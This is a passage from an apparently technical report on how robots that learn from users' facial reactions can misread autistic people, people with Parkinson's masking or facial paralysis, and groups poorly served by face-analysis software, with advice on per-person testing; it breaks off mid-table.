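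Photographs of posed faces leave out most of what happens when someone reacts to an event. In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) showed non-autistic viewers videos, filmed earlier by Sheppard and colleagues, of autistic and non-autistic people reacting to an experimenter's unusual greeting. The viewers rated the autistic people less favourably. They also gave lower ratings to people whose reactions were harder to read, whether or not those people were autistic (r = 0.58 and 0.63 in two studies). Perhaps viewers dislike being unable to read someone, but the correlation could have other causes.

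Autistic people's beliefs about their own abilities give some support to the idea that they understand one another. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, autistic participants thought they were particularly bad at reading non-autistic people, but reported no such difficulty with other autistic people. However, these are only beliefs, and the pattern did not appear when Brewer and colleagues had observers identify actual expressions.

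There is fairly good evidence that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other's expressions, and much weaker evidence for a shared autistic way of using the face. Keating and Cook, in *Facial expression production and recognition in autism spectrum disorders*, also conclude that the misreading is mutual. If autistic expressions are as individual as Brewer and colleagues think, a robot with one reaction mapping for autistic people and another for everyone else would misread many autistic people. Fitting a model to each person, as some engineers have done for autistic children, makes more sense.

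### When non-autistic people label the data

A reaction mapping can only be as accurate as its labels. Suppose non-autistic annotators are right 70% of the time when they judge whether an autistic teacher approves. A model that copied them perfectly would also be right 70% of the time, but it would score 100% when tested against their labels, so the builder would not know that anything was wrong.

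Cleaning up the labels can make this worse. Grossard, Dapogny and colleagues (2020), in *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful*, asked 36 autistic and 157 non-autistic children to pose joy, anger, sadness and a neutral face. Adult raters scored how recognisable and believable each expression was. They agreed less about the autistic children (0.79 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the others (0.92 to 0.93).

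To give their software clear examples, the researchers then kept only expressions that scored above 7 out of 10, which left 48.8% of the non-autistic children's clips and 40.8% of the autistic children's. A filter like this discards more of the footage of people whom the raters find hard to read, which is the footage a robot most needs to learn from. Even with the clearer clips, the software often mistook autistic children's anger for happiness, and a robot that made this mistake would take a complaint as praise.

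The raters were on the research team and knew which children were autistic, so their expectations may have affected the scores. Annotators without this knowledge would avoid that bias, but they could still misread the faces.

Builders can reduce these problems by giving annotators a "can't tell" option, as Jacques and colleagues did, so that guesses aren't recorded as facts. They can also measure individual facial movements instead of using ready-made emotion labels. Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues warn that emotion scores from software trained on non-autistic people probably don't apply to autistic people. Hiring autistic annotators might help, although Brewer and colleagues' results suggest that they would also misread many faces. The most reliable label is still the teacher's own answer, which the teacher can give without disclosing a diagnosis.

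## Teachers with Parkinson's disease and other limits on facial movement

Parkinson's disease can greatly reduce a person's facial movement without changing what the person wants. The disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to start and control movement. People who have it move slowly and stiffly, and many tremble at rest. Their faces often move less too, a symptom called hypomimia, or facial masking. A robot that has read someone's face correctly for years might begin to misread it if that person develops the symptom.

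### What stops moving

Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024), in *The Story behind the Mask*, describe how facial masking usually progresses in Parkinson's disease. People blink less, often early in the disease. Later they move their mouths less and smile spontaneously less often. In severe cases the whole face is nearly still, with the lips parted. Masking usually affects both sides of the face equally, even when a person's other symptoms are worse on one side, so aiming a camera at the less affected side helps little.

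Clinicians score masking from 0 to 4 on one item of the MDS-UPDRS, the standard rating scale for Parkinson's disease.

| Score | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal expression |
| 1 | Less blinking, but no other change |
| 2 | Less movement around the mouth as well, such as fewer spontaneous smiles |
| 3 | Lips parted some of the time when the mouth is at rest |
| 4 | Lips parted most of the time when the mouth is at rest |

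Bianchini and colleagues warn that different clinicians often give the same face different scores, and that the scale's five steps may be too few to show small changes.

*Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease* (Gaiera, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking affects between 39% and 65% of people with Parkinson's disease, and that 2% to 3% of people over 65 have the disease. Multiplying these figures suggests that between one in 130 and one in 50 people over 65 have a masked face. Builders of robots for older people should expect some users to have one.

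A diagnosis of Parkinson's disease is a poor guide to how much a particular person's face moves. Gunnery, Naumova and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, filmed patients talking about something they had enjoyed. They chose eight people with varying degrees of masking and coded the most expressive 20 seconds of each recording frame by frame. One man used only three action units, while one woman used 12. Another man had his lip corners raised for 62.5% of the clip, at times at the scale's maximum intensity. As masking increased, movements became fewer, shorter and weaker, and different parts of the face moved together less.

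### Smiles and frowns

Parkinson's disease may affect smiles more than frowns. In *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*, Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues (2016) used electrodes to record the facial muscles of 27 patients and 28 healthy people of similar age as they watched videos of actors speaking or singing with calm, happy, sad, angry or fearful expression. People tend to copy the expressions they see, faintly and without meaning to, so watching a happy actor should somewhat activate the muscle that pulls up the lip corners.

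When the actor was happy, that muscle's activity rose by an average of 0.50 in the healthy group and by 0.02 in the patients, which is indistinguishable from no response. (The paper's abstract gives 0.26 for the healthy group, but according to the results section this is the average for both groups together.) The muscle that lowers the brow responded to sad and fearful actors about equally in both groups. Even healthy people didn't frown at the angry actors as expected, so the experiment can't show whether patients' anger would be visible.

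Livingstone and colleagues measured each muscle's activity in standard deviations of that person's own recording, so someone whose every movement was half the usual size would still get the usual score. The activity of the patients' smiling muscles barely differed between happy actors and the others, even compared with those muscles' own background activity, so the problem wasn't just smaller movements. In the formula's terms, g was small relative to σ, so, as with teacher E, making a robot more sensitive wouldn't help. The result for the brow, however, suggests that a robot might be able to read a patient's frowns if it adjusted to the size of that patient's movements.

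These patients had only mild masking, with an average clinical score of 1.07. At that level a clinician would mostly notice reduced blinking, which many learners ignore. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot can read someone's smiles.

Kang, Derva and colleagues (2019), in *Voluntary and spontaneous facial mimicry toward other's emotional expression*, measured muscle activity without rescaling it to each person's variation, so their results show how much weaker the patients' responses were. They tested 20 patients with Parkinson's disease, who had stopped their medication at least 12 hours earlier, and 20 healthy people. Participants watched some videos of changing faces without instructions and deliberately copied the expressions in other videos. The table gives the patients' average response as a percentage of the healthy group's, after subtracting each group's response to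 neutral faces.

| Muscle and type of face | Just watching | Copying on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling muscle, joyful faces | 40% | 37% |
| Frowning muscle, angry faces | 56% | 33% |
| Frowning muscle, sad faces | 33% | 21% |

Here frowns shrank about as much as smiles. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a patient's frown could be much smaller than other people's and still stand out from the rest of that patient's facial activity. The patients in the second study were also off their medication. Some of the percentages are imprecise, and the difference between the groups in frowning while watching angry faces could be due to chance.

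Kang and colleagues' patients did not score reliably lower than the healthy group on a questionnaire about their own expressiveness. A builder who relied on such a questionnaire could easily miss the change in the patients' faces.

Both experiments recorded people copying other faces rather than reacting to events. Two short conference reports come closer to what a robot would see, because the researchers filmed people watching amusing videos. Obika, Trompeta and colleagues (2025), in *Hypomimia in triggered smiling in patients with Parkinson's disease*, compared 53 patients with 19 healthy people. Four of the 17 action units they measured were reliably weaker in patients, all in the lower face and including the smile (AU12). Grover, Foltynie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson's Disease*, compared 30 patients with 30 healthy people and also found weaker smiles,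 but cheek raising (AU6) was reduced even more. The two teams used different software, which may be why their findings about the cheeks differ. If Grover and colleagues are right, software that requires raised cheeks will discount many of these teachers' smiles too.

The loss of smiles may matter less to a robot than to the people around the patient, since smiles gave the coffee-making robot so little information. But if a robot counts smiles as approval, a teacher who can still frown visibly but can hardly smile will seem to give only negative feedback, as teacher B did.

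### Spontaneous and posed movement

Doctors traditionally thought of masking as a loss of spontaneous expression. Different but partly overlapping brain pathways control spontaneous and deliberate facial movements. Prenger and MacDonald (2018), in *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, explain that spontaneous expressions depend on a habitual-action circuit that Parkinson's disease damages especially badly.

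Studies have consistently found that people with Parkinson's disease have reduced spontaneous expression, but some have found their posed expressions normal and others haven't (Bologna et al., 2016). One laboratory got both results. Simons, Ellgring and Smith Pasqualini (2003), in *Disturbance of spontaneous and posed facial expressions in Parkinson's disease*, found that 22 patients could pose emotions as well as 22 healthy people, although they were worse at copying particular muscle movements. Simons, Smith Pasqualini and colleagues (2004), in *Emotional and nonemotional facial expressions in people with Parkinson's disease*, found that 19 patients had more difficulty than 26 healthy people both with posing emotions and with copying muscle movements. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, deliberate copying was impaired at least as much as unprompted copying.

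Deliberate facial movement is often impaired too, but a builder still shouldn't calibrate a robot by asking its owner to smile for the camera. Gunnery and colleagues describe a study of six patients in which some could raise their cheeks in a smile on request but didn't do so spontaneously. Calibrating to the requested smile would set the threshold too high for these people's everyday reactions, so the robot would mistake their faint smiles for indifference.

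People often smile involuntarily just after they whistle, so researchers can use whistling to study unprompted smiles. *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease through the whistle–smile reflex* (2026) reports that 44% of 50 patients with Parkinson's smiled after whistling, compared with 72% of 22 healthy people.

*Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* (Prenger, Madray and colleagues, 2020) describes a better-known experiment in which researchers gave participants an unexpected present at the end of a study. It reports that 73% of patients smiled, compared with 84% of healthy people. Only 36% of the patients smiled with wrinkles at the corners of their eyes, but there is no matching figure for the healthy group. The paper attributes the experiment to Simons and colleagues (2003), whose abstract describes reactions to unpleasant smells and doesn't mention a gift.

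The patients' percentages match 16 and eight people out of 22. No number of people out of 22 makes 84%, however, so if the figures come from that study, the count probably leaves out some of the healthy participants. In groups of this size, the difference between 73% and 84% is two or three people, which could easily be due to chance. The muscle recordings are much better evidence that smiles weaken, and they also measure the size of the response, which a count of who smiled does not.

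The 2003 experiment also found that patients were less successful than healthy people at exaggerating a negative expression or covering it with a different one. A host with Parkinson's disease may therefore be less able to hide annoyance at spilt soup behind a polite smile. The movement that remains in a masked face could give a robot a slightly more reliable sign of what the person feels than the same movement in other faces, though nobody seems to have tested this with robots.

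### Whether the feeling is still there

Patients' reports suggest that much of their feeling survives. In the 2004 study by Simons and colleagues, patients moved their faces less than healthy people while watching amusing videos but, according to Prenger and MacDonald, reported about as much amusement. The patients' expressions also still varied with their feelings and with the social situation. Their gain was therefore low but not zero, so a robot could learn something from their faces.

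Prenger and colleagues go further and state that masking doesn't reduce people's ability to feel emotions, but they cite only one study for this, from 1995. Other evidence makes it hard to be so sure about every patient. Bianchini and colleagues describe two studies in which patients with more masking were also more apathetic, meaning that they had less motivation and interest in things. Two others linked masking to poorer cognition. (If a clinician scored the apathy, the still face may have influenced the score.)

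The evidence on depression is mixed, but depression can't explain all of the lost movement. Livingstone and colleagues excluded people with more than mild depression, and the difference in smiling remained after they adjusted for participants' depression scores.

Many people with Parkinson's disease also have trouble recognising other people's emotions, although studies disagree about how common this is and which emotions it affects. Most of the studies that Bianchini and colleagues reviewed found that this difficulty was correlated with reduced facial expression, but Bologna et al. found no relationship between the two. Even a well-established correlation wouldn't show that patients feel less, because recognising an emotion in someone else is different from feeling it.

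Apathy and masking are hard for a robot to tell apart because the score x = b + g·v + noise depends on the gain g and the evaluation v only through their product. If someone's gain halves because their face has stiffened, the score changes just as it would if they cared half as much about where the mugs go. The robot should amplify the person's reactions in the first case and leave them alone in the second. Video of the face can't distinguish the two cases, so the robot has to ask.

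### How observers read a masked face

People who see a masked face often don't realise that they are missing information, and take the stillness for an expression. Gunnery and colleagues note that the more severe the masking, the more likely other people, including clinicians, are to see the person as depressed, apathetic, anxious, bored or unsociable, whatever the person is really like.

Gaiera and colleagues summarise several experiments that support this. In the largest, Linda Tickle-Degnen and colleagues had 159 clinicians and 125 students judge 24 patients. The participants thought patients with more facial masking were more depressed, less sociable and less mentally competent. Professional experience reduces the error but doesn't remove it. When 80 health workers and trainees judged how extraverted patients were, they gave masking too much weight, and the novices did so more than the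 experts.

Patients' neighbours and friends may make the same mistake. In an experiment by Hemmesch, Tickle-Degnen and Zebrowitz, 58 older adults were less interested in getting to know women with more masking, but masking made no clear difference to how they rated men. The researchers suggested that people expect women to be expressive. But the participants saw only six women and six men, so other differences between these people could have produced the result. In a later experiment by Hemmesch, older adults formed worse impressions of patients who had either a masked face or unusual body movements. Some researchers have proposed robots that would express a patient's feelings to other people.

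A robot that learned from observers' labels would learn their mistakes too. Builders often try to improve labels by combining several people's answers, which works when annotators make different mistakes and are usually right. Here, they are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose an annotator choosing between "pleased" and "not pleased" recognises a pleased patient 40% of the time. If five such annotators judge a pleased patient independently, their majority label will be right only 32% of the time. The annotators will also agree with one another more often than not, so the builder may think the labels are good.

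In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, observers recognised patients' posed happiness, anger and sadness less accurately than healthy people's, and with less confidence. Discarding doubtful labels would have the same drawback here as it did with the autistic children's clips, and the teacher's own answer is again the safer label. Face-analysis software may also make errors on masked faces, so the builder needs to test the software.

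### A face that changes with the medicine

Most of the differences between teachers described so far are fairly stable, but the expressivity of a patient's face may change within a few hours. The main medicine for Parkinson's disease is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. As the disease advances, the benefit of each dose often wears off before the next one is due. Doctors describe patients as "on" when the medicine is working and "off" when it isn't.

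Bianchini and colleagues review the evidence that levodopa makes patients' faces more mobile. In the largest study, clinicians rated 89 patients on and off levodopa and saw less masking when they were on it. Another study, which measured movement in videos by computer, found the same. But most of these studies were small, and the raters generally knew whether the patient had taken the drug. Grover and colleagues filmed 30 patients on and off levodopa and found no statistically significant difference in smiles (p = 0.49) or raised cheeks (p = 0.085). Even on levodopa, the patients smiled less than healthy people. Thirty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Prenger and colleagues report that some patients take extra medicine to make their faces more mobile. Levodopa most likely helps some patients' faces move somewhat more but doesn't restore normal movement.

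Even a partial effect could mislead a robot. A fictional teacher, F, has Parkinson's disease. An hour after a dose, F has b = 0, g = 1 and σ = 0.5. When the dose has worn off, F's face droops slightly and moves half as far, so b = −0.25 and g = 0.5, while σ stays at 0.5. The builder set up the robot while a dose was working, with cut-offs of 0.5 for approval and −0.5 for disapproval.

| | Counts as approval | No feedback | Counts as disapproval |
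|---|---|---|---|
| On, F approves | 84.1% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| On, F disapproves | 0.1% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Off, F approves | 30.9% | 62.5% | 6.7% |
| Off, F disapproves | 0.6% | 30.2% | 69.1% |

Suppose F likes seven in ten of the robot's actions at any time of day. The robot receives an average reward of about 0.34 per action when F is on and −0.04 when F is off. If it always vacuums after F's morning dose and folds laundry just before the next one, it will infer that F likes the vacuuming and doesn't care for the laundry, even though the difference in reward comes from the timing of F's medication.

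A robot that adjusted its cut-offs to F's state would avoid this mistake, but it would still learn less during F's off hours. It would read a single reaction from F as reliably as one from teacher A when F was on (98%), but only as reliably as one from teacher B when F was off (84%).

Long-term treatment with the medicine can also add noise by causing dyskinesia, which is involuntary twisting or jerking. Livingstone and colleagues had to discard the brow and forehead recordings of one patient whose forehead moved in this way. A robot that measured only the amount of movement would rate such a person's face as most informative when it moved most, which may be wrong.

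A robot could misread a teacher's resting face throughout the day. A severely masked face has parted lips and wide eyes, and in Choi and colleagues' study the software mistook naturally large eyes for fear. Subtracting the readings from the teacher's own resting face would correct for this, as long as the robot had measured them recently.

Delay seems to matter less. Livingstone and colleagues' patients began to smile about 1.14 seconds after the video started, compared with 0.79 seconds for healthy people. The difference is significant only in a one-sided test, and a third of a second is negligible for a robot that watches for several seconds after each event. Reactions may also fade with repetition. In Parkinson's disease, repeated movements typically become smaller and slower. If that applies to facial reactions, a teacher's tenth smile of a session could be smaller than the first even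 though the teacher is just as pleased.

Masking usually worsens as the disease progresses, though treatment may reduce it. Bianchini and colleagues describe small trials in which facial exercises or voice therapy increased patients' facial movement. In either case, if a robot kept the settings from its first week, they would gradually become inaccurate.

### Facial paralysis and schizophrenia

Calibration can't help if a teacher's face is completely paralysed. People with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth, have weak or paralysed facial muscles, usually on both sides. If a teacher can't move their face at all, g is zero for every facial movement, and the score contains only the resting level and noise. A robot needs to use something other than the face to learn from that teacher.

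Moebius syndrome also shows that people with still faces don't necessarily have difficulty understanding emotions. Anzani et al. (2025) point out that people with the syndrome recognise other people's expressions normally. People with Moebius syndrome may face the same prejudice as people with Parkinson's disease, since Prenger and colleagues cite evidence that observers form negative impressions of people with facial paralysis.

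Damage to particular parts of the brain can create a sharper difference between posed and spontaneous facial movement than Parkinson's disease does. According to Bianchini and colleagues, people with damage to the brain's motor areas often can't move part of the face on request, yet it still moves when they feel an emotion. Damage elsewhere, for example to the thalamus deep in the brain, can leave people able to move part of the face on request but not when they feel an emotion. A robot that used requested smiles to predict spontaneous ones would therefore make errors with both groups.

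Schizophrenia can also reduce facial expression, and patients who show little often report feelings about as strong as other people's when they watch emotional films. As with Parkinson's disease, this isn't true of everyone, because some people with schizophrenia also lose motivation. Certain antipsychotic medicines can also cause stiffness and a masked face, so a robot's owner may become less expressive after a change of prescription.

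## Testing the software and the learner person by person

Before a robot goes on sale, its builder can test whether it will misread people with masked faces, dark skin or unusual smiles. The builder starts with the software that measures the face, because if it can't locate someone's mouth, no improvement to the reaction mapping will help that person. The builder then tests the whole learner on people who weren't in its training data and scores it separately for each person.

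### Whether the software finds the face

In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) ran FaceReader 9.1, a widely used commercial program that scores action units, on 10,710 portraits from an AI image generator and counted how often it failed to find a face. The portraits were split roughly equally between women and men, between people aged 20 to 35 and 75 to 93, and among five ethnic groups. Each synthetic person had a neutral picture and an expressive one, which showed either pain or something else, such as laughing or talking.

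| Synthetic faces | Pain | Other expression | Neutral | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29.9% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 11.4% |
| South Asian | 17.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 7.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| White | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| East Asian | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

FaceReader also missed older faces more often than younger ones (6.8% vs. 1.2%) and men's faces more often than women's (6.6% vs. 2.0%). It missed 18.8% of Black men's faces.

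In every group, the software failed to detect faces most often when they showed pain. If a robot had the same trouble with real grimaces, it would detect about 96 out of 100 from a White owner and 70 out of 100 from a Black owner. A robot that treats no detected reaction as approval would record the Black owner's 30 missed grimaces as approvals. A builder who tests only with neutral faces would see little of this problem.

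The pictures are synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to real people. Poor picture quality probably doesn't explain the differences between groups, since an automatic quality score was almost identical for all five. But the generator may draw pain differently from how real faces show it. Video also gives software many chances to find a face during one reaction, and annoyance at a robot rarely looks like severe pain.

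The choice of program also matters with real recordings. Bishay (2026), in *AFFDEX2 vs Open Source Toolkits*, ran three programs on 7,805 videos filmed in everyday conditions. AFFDEX 2.0 and OpenFace 2.0 each found a face in about 95% of frames, and LibreFace in 83%. Bishay works for iMotions, which sells AFFDEX. Even at 95%, the software might miss a few frames of everybody, which hardly matters, or every frame of one person in 20.

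### Whether it finds the mouth and eyebrows

Many programs then place landmarks on the face, points such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested seven landmark detectors on 688 frontal images of 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia. They counted an image as a success if the typical error was under 5% of the face's diagonal. The average success rate across the detectors was 80% for people without dementia and 64% for people with it. For the mouth alone, the rates were 92% and 83%.

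Age may be part of the reason, as well as dementia. Taati and colleagues describe a largely overlapping sample from the same recordings, in which the people with dementia were about seven years older on average. *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction* (2026) found that other face software, which fits a three-dimensional model to a face, made larger errors on older faces in nearly every region because the models smoothed away folds and creases.

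Retraining a detector on the people it works poorly for can reduce its errors, but doesn't always close the gap between groups. When Asgarian and colleagues tried this, accuracy improved for both groups but the gap remained. Retraining worked better in *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (2019), where the average error for patients with facial paralysis fell from 8.56 to 6.03, slightly below the 6.87 for healthy people. Because results vary, a builder has to repeat the test after retraining. These detectors are old, and current ones may do better. *Estimation of Orofacial Kinematics in Parkinson's Disease* (2020) also lists among its limitations that ready-made landmark models make larger errors on elderly people and patients with neurological diseases.

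### Whether it measures the movement

Researchers usually check how well software scores action units by comparing it with trained human coders. *More than just smiling* did this for the 25 action units that FaceReader scored and kept only 10, requiring an F1 score of at least 0.65 out of 1. F1 combines recall (the share of real movements that the software detects) with precision (the share of its detections that are real). The researchers note that such programs can miss tiny movements and mistake shadows for muscle activity.

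*Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment* compared another program, PyAFAR, with human coders on 26 videos. The software and the coders agreed much better about when a movement was absent than about when it was present. High overall accuracy can be misleading, because if someone smiles in 2% of frames, a program that never detects a smile is still right in 98% of them.

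This matters most for people whose faces rarely move. Suppose a program detects 80% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 5% of the other frames. If a person smiles in 20% of frames, 80% of the detected smiles are real. If a person smiles in only 2% of frames, that share drops to 25% and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.38, even though the program's error rates are the same. A builder should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate for each person, since a low F1 may only mean that the person seldom smiles. The low score still matters for that person, because three out of four smiles the robot detects aren't real.

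Small movements are also easier to miss. Hsu and Sato (2023), in *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding*, recorded the smiling muscle with electrodes while FaceReader, Py-Feat and OpenFace scored video of the same faces. The programs' scores rose and fell with the muscle's activity, with a lag of only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, but all three programs were less sensitive and less accurate than the electrodes.

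There is little good evidence on which groups are measured worst. *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (2025) says that researchers have documented differences between genders and ethnic groups in action-unit detection. But *Quantifying Dynamic Facial Motion Using Parametrically Controlled Photorealistic Avatars* says the possible biases of two popular programs, AFAR and OpenFace, are still not well enough characterised.

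Comparisons by skin tone can rest on very few people. In *DeepFN* (2021), which used a standard collection of recordings, seven people met the criteria for lighter skin and eight for darker skin. Two of the seven and six of the eight were women, so a difference between the groups could come from gender instead of skin tone. Skin tone is also hard to measure. According to *TrustSkin* (2025), lighting strongly affects the measurement, and the popular Fitzpatrick scale is biased toward lighter skin, which makes it unsuitable for fairness tests.

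Upgrading the software means repeating these checks. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* points out that programs detect different sets of action units, which changes their results. Hu and colleagues trained OpenFace 3.0 on diverse populations, but a builder still needs to measure whether it works equally well for each of those populations.

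### A finished detector can be biased too

Some software goes beyond action units and reports an expression, such as pain. Taati and colleagues ran an existing pain detector on their synthetic portraits and measured its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen picture of pain a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without pain. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUROC was 0.749 for women and 0.670 for men, and 0.729 for younger faces and 0.663 for older ones. For older East Asian faces it was 0.623.

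The detector's developers had found no large difference between women and men when they tested it on real people. Taati and colleagues suggest that the earlier sample was too small to show one. Another of their experiments is evidence against a different explanation, that the image generator draws men's pain less clearly. New models trained only on synthetic women scored 0.750 on men and 0.771 on women, so the men's pictures did contain the necessary information. The same models scored 0.798 on younger faces and 0.711 on older ones, so the gap between ages may come partly from the pictures.

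### Biased measurement and biased labels

Suppose two people smile equally widely at a robot. If the software gives one smile a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the measurement is biased and the builder needs better software. If it gives both a 2, but annotators label one person "pleased" and the other "just being polite", the labels are biased and the builder needs better ones. Either way, a robot that learns from this data will underestimate one person's approval.

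A builder can find biased measurement by comparing the software's scores with those of trained coders or with electrode readings, separately for each group. To find biased labels, the builder can take faces with the same action-unit scores and check whether annotators label them the same way in every group. The check on labels only works if the measurements are sound, so the measurement check comes first.

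*Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) tested OpenFace on 24,600 expert-coded images before using it to look for gender bias in people's labels of happiness and anger. OpenFace was right about raised cheeks (AU6) 85.9% of the time for men and 86.0% for women, and about smiles (AU12) 88.7% of the time for men and 88.5% for women. Neither difference was significant. F1 for smiles differed slightly more, at 0.830 for men and 0.866 for women. This is reasonable evidence that OpenFace measured these two movements about equally well in men and women, but it doesn't cover lowered brows, age or skin tone.

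The robot can still be wrong when both checks find no problems. If a teacher smiles when the robot fails, the software may measure the smile accurately and every annotator may agree that it looks happy. The builder will only discover the mistake by asking the teacher what the smile meant.

### Asking the teacher

Testing the whole learner requires the teachers' own answers. In a simple version of the test, the builder shows every teacher the same mixture of robot successes and failures, asks after each action whether they liked what the robot did, and then compares their answers with the reaction mapping's output.

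*Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of having people rate a robot's actions. Forty people posed for a robot photographer that sometimes looked away from them or told jokes. They then watched the video and rated each of the robot's actions from 1 to 7 for skill, social appropriateness and entertainment. People found it easier to remember what had happened when they rated the actions after every photo instead of after every three. Each set of three photos took an average of 279 seconds to rate when people gave all three ratings for one action before moving on to the next, compared with 427 seconds when they rated one quality at a time. Someone testing a robot that moves mugs could probably manage with a single rating, which would be faster still.

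### Testing people the learner has never seen

As with the neck-worn camera, tests on people already in the training data tend to give higher scores. The best-known study of learning from faces relied mainly on such a test. Cui and colleagues recorded 17 people, ten men and seven women, watching the simulated taxi. They were mostly computer science students, aged 18 to 28 and 20 on average. The published description doesn't mention their ethnicity or health. The researchers set aside one of each person's three episodes for the final test, so the model had already trained on other footage of everyone in the test.

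The model had to rank three events by value: picking up a passenger, hitting a roadblock and hitting a parked car. Cui and colleagues scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The researchers plotted a score for each person, which is still good practice. Overall, the model did significantly better than guessing.

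Six of the researchers also tried the task, watching the viewers' faces without being told which event was which. The best averaged 0.57, which means putting about 78% of pairs in the right order. The worst averaged −0.18, and the average for all six was 0.21. When the model ranked events from the same episodes, it did badly, with a few exceptions, on the people the researchers had found hard to read.

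Perhaps those people's faces revealed little about what they thought. But the model and the judges may also have made similar mistakes. During training, the model had to predict gestures such as smiles and frowns that two of the researchers had marked in the videos, so it may have learned to look for the same things they did.

The live test did use new people, but only ten. The pandemic had interrupted normal research, so the researchers recruited friends and tested them at home. The friends weren't paid, so they had no financial reason to care about the taxi, and they hadn't practised driving it. The researchers suspect that both changes made the results worse. In three of the ten sessions, the taxi ended up fairly sure of a ranking that put passengers first. Cui and colleagues expected any one model to serve some populations better than others, and they suggest that training on the individual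 user might protect underserved groups.

Later studies have mostly left the question open. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, 26 people talked to a robot that failed three times, and the researchers trained a separate model for each person. The best models classified video frames as coming from before or after the first error with an average accuracy of 93.5% and a standard deviation of only 3.2 percentage points between people.

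That result may be inflated because the researchers shuffled the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the test set probably contained near-copies of the training frames. The labels also depended only on time. If someone slumped in their chair halfway through, a model could use the slump to identify the later frames, whatever the person thought of the robot.

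A harder version of the test shows more clearly how people differ. The researchers trained each model on the person's reactions to the first error and tested it on reactions to the second and third. Average accuracy fell to 74.0%, and the standard deviation rose to 14.7 points. If the scores followed a normal curve, accuracy would be below 50% for about one person in 20.

Unlike those models, the robot arm that pauses when its user looks troubled was tested on new people. Stiber and colleagues trained its face-reading software on an earlier set of recordings and tested the complete system on 14 other people. The system's perfect record of detecting errors includes errors that users reported aloud. Facial movement triggered only about 23% of the detections in the assembly task and 46% in a packing task. A user whose face never moved could therefore have counted as a perfect success by reporting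 every mistake aloud. The researchers didn't report results for each person, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

In the photographer study, Zhang and colleagues tested their model on each of the 40 participants after training it on the other 39. Its predictions of the skill ratings were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly better than always guessing the average rating. For social appropriateness and entertainment, it wasn't significantly better. The model also received the robot's action as an input, so it could have learned that people dislike a photographer that looks away, without learning much from their faces. Zhang and colleagues report only averages, but their standard error implies that the typical error varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

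The coffee robot's customers did things that a test in a quiet room would miss. Stiber and colleagues found that customers lost interest in six of the 13 visits in which the robot made several errors, and stepped in to help in nine. People filmed the robot in 44% of visits, and their phones often hid their faces. The researchers didn't train a detector on these reactions or collect customers' ages, genders or backgrounds, so we can't tell from the study whose reactions a robot would miss. The percentages are also of visits and errors, not people, and one customer came back seven times.

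### Why the average isn't enough

Suppose a learner reads nine people correctly 95% of the time and a tenth person 45% of the time. The average is 90%, which looks good, but for the tenth person the learner is less accurate than a coin toss.

A single score per person can also hide a problem, because a robot might recognise all of someone's disapproval and none of their approval and still be right half the time. The builder should therefore report each person's scores for approval and disapproval separately, and count how often the robot mistook one for the other, since those mistakes teach it the opposite of what the person wants.

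Each person has to react to enough events to give a reliable estimate of how accurately the robot reads them. If a robot is right about 12 of someone's 20 reactions, its true accuracy for that person could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 60 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Low scores also occur by chance. If 17 people were all equally easy to read, with a true accuracy of 75%, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them scored 60% or less on 20 events. It makes sense to retest the people with the lowest scores before concluding that the robot can't read them.

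### Plotting accuracy against expressivity

The builder can now plot each person on a graph, with facial expressivity along the bottom and the learner's accuracy up the side. If the learner is less accurate for still-faced people, the points will rise from left to right. The measure of expressivity should come from different footage than the measure of accuracy. Otherwise, a chance burst of clear reactions would raise both numbers and make them look linked when they aren't.

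None of these robot studies compares accuracy for each person with how much that person's face moves. The closest evidence is Kavanagh and colleagues' finding, from 47 people on video calls, that human raters read expressive people no more accurately than others.

Small samples make such a link very easy to miss. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real correlation r with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people this takes is approximately

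n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh r is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For a correlation of 0.5, artanh r is 0.549, so n is 5.10² + 3, or about 29 people. A correlation of 0.3 takes 85. The table turns the formula around and gives the smallest correlation that each study had enough people to detect reliably.

| Study | Did the model face new people? | People | Smallest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
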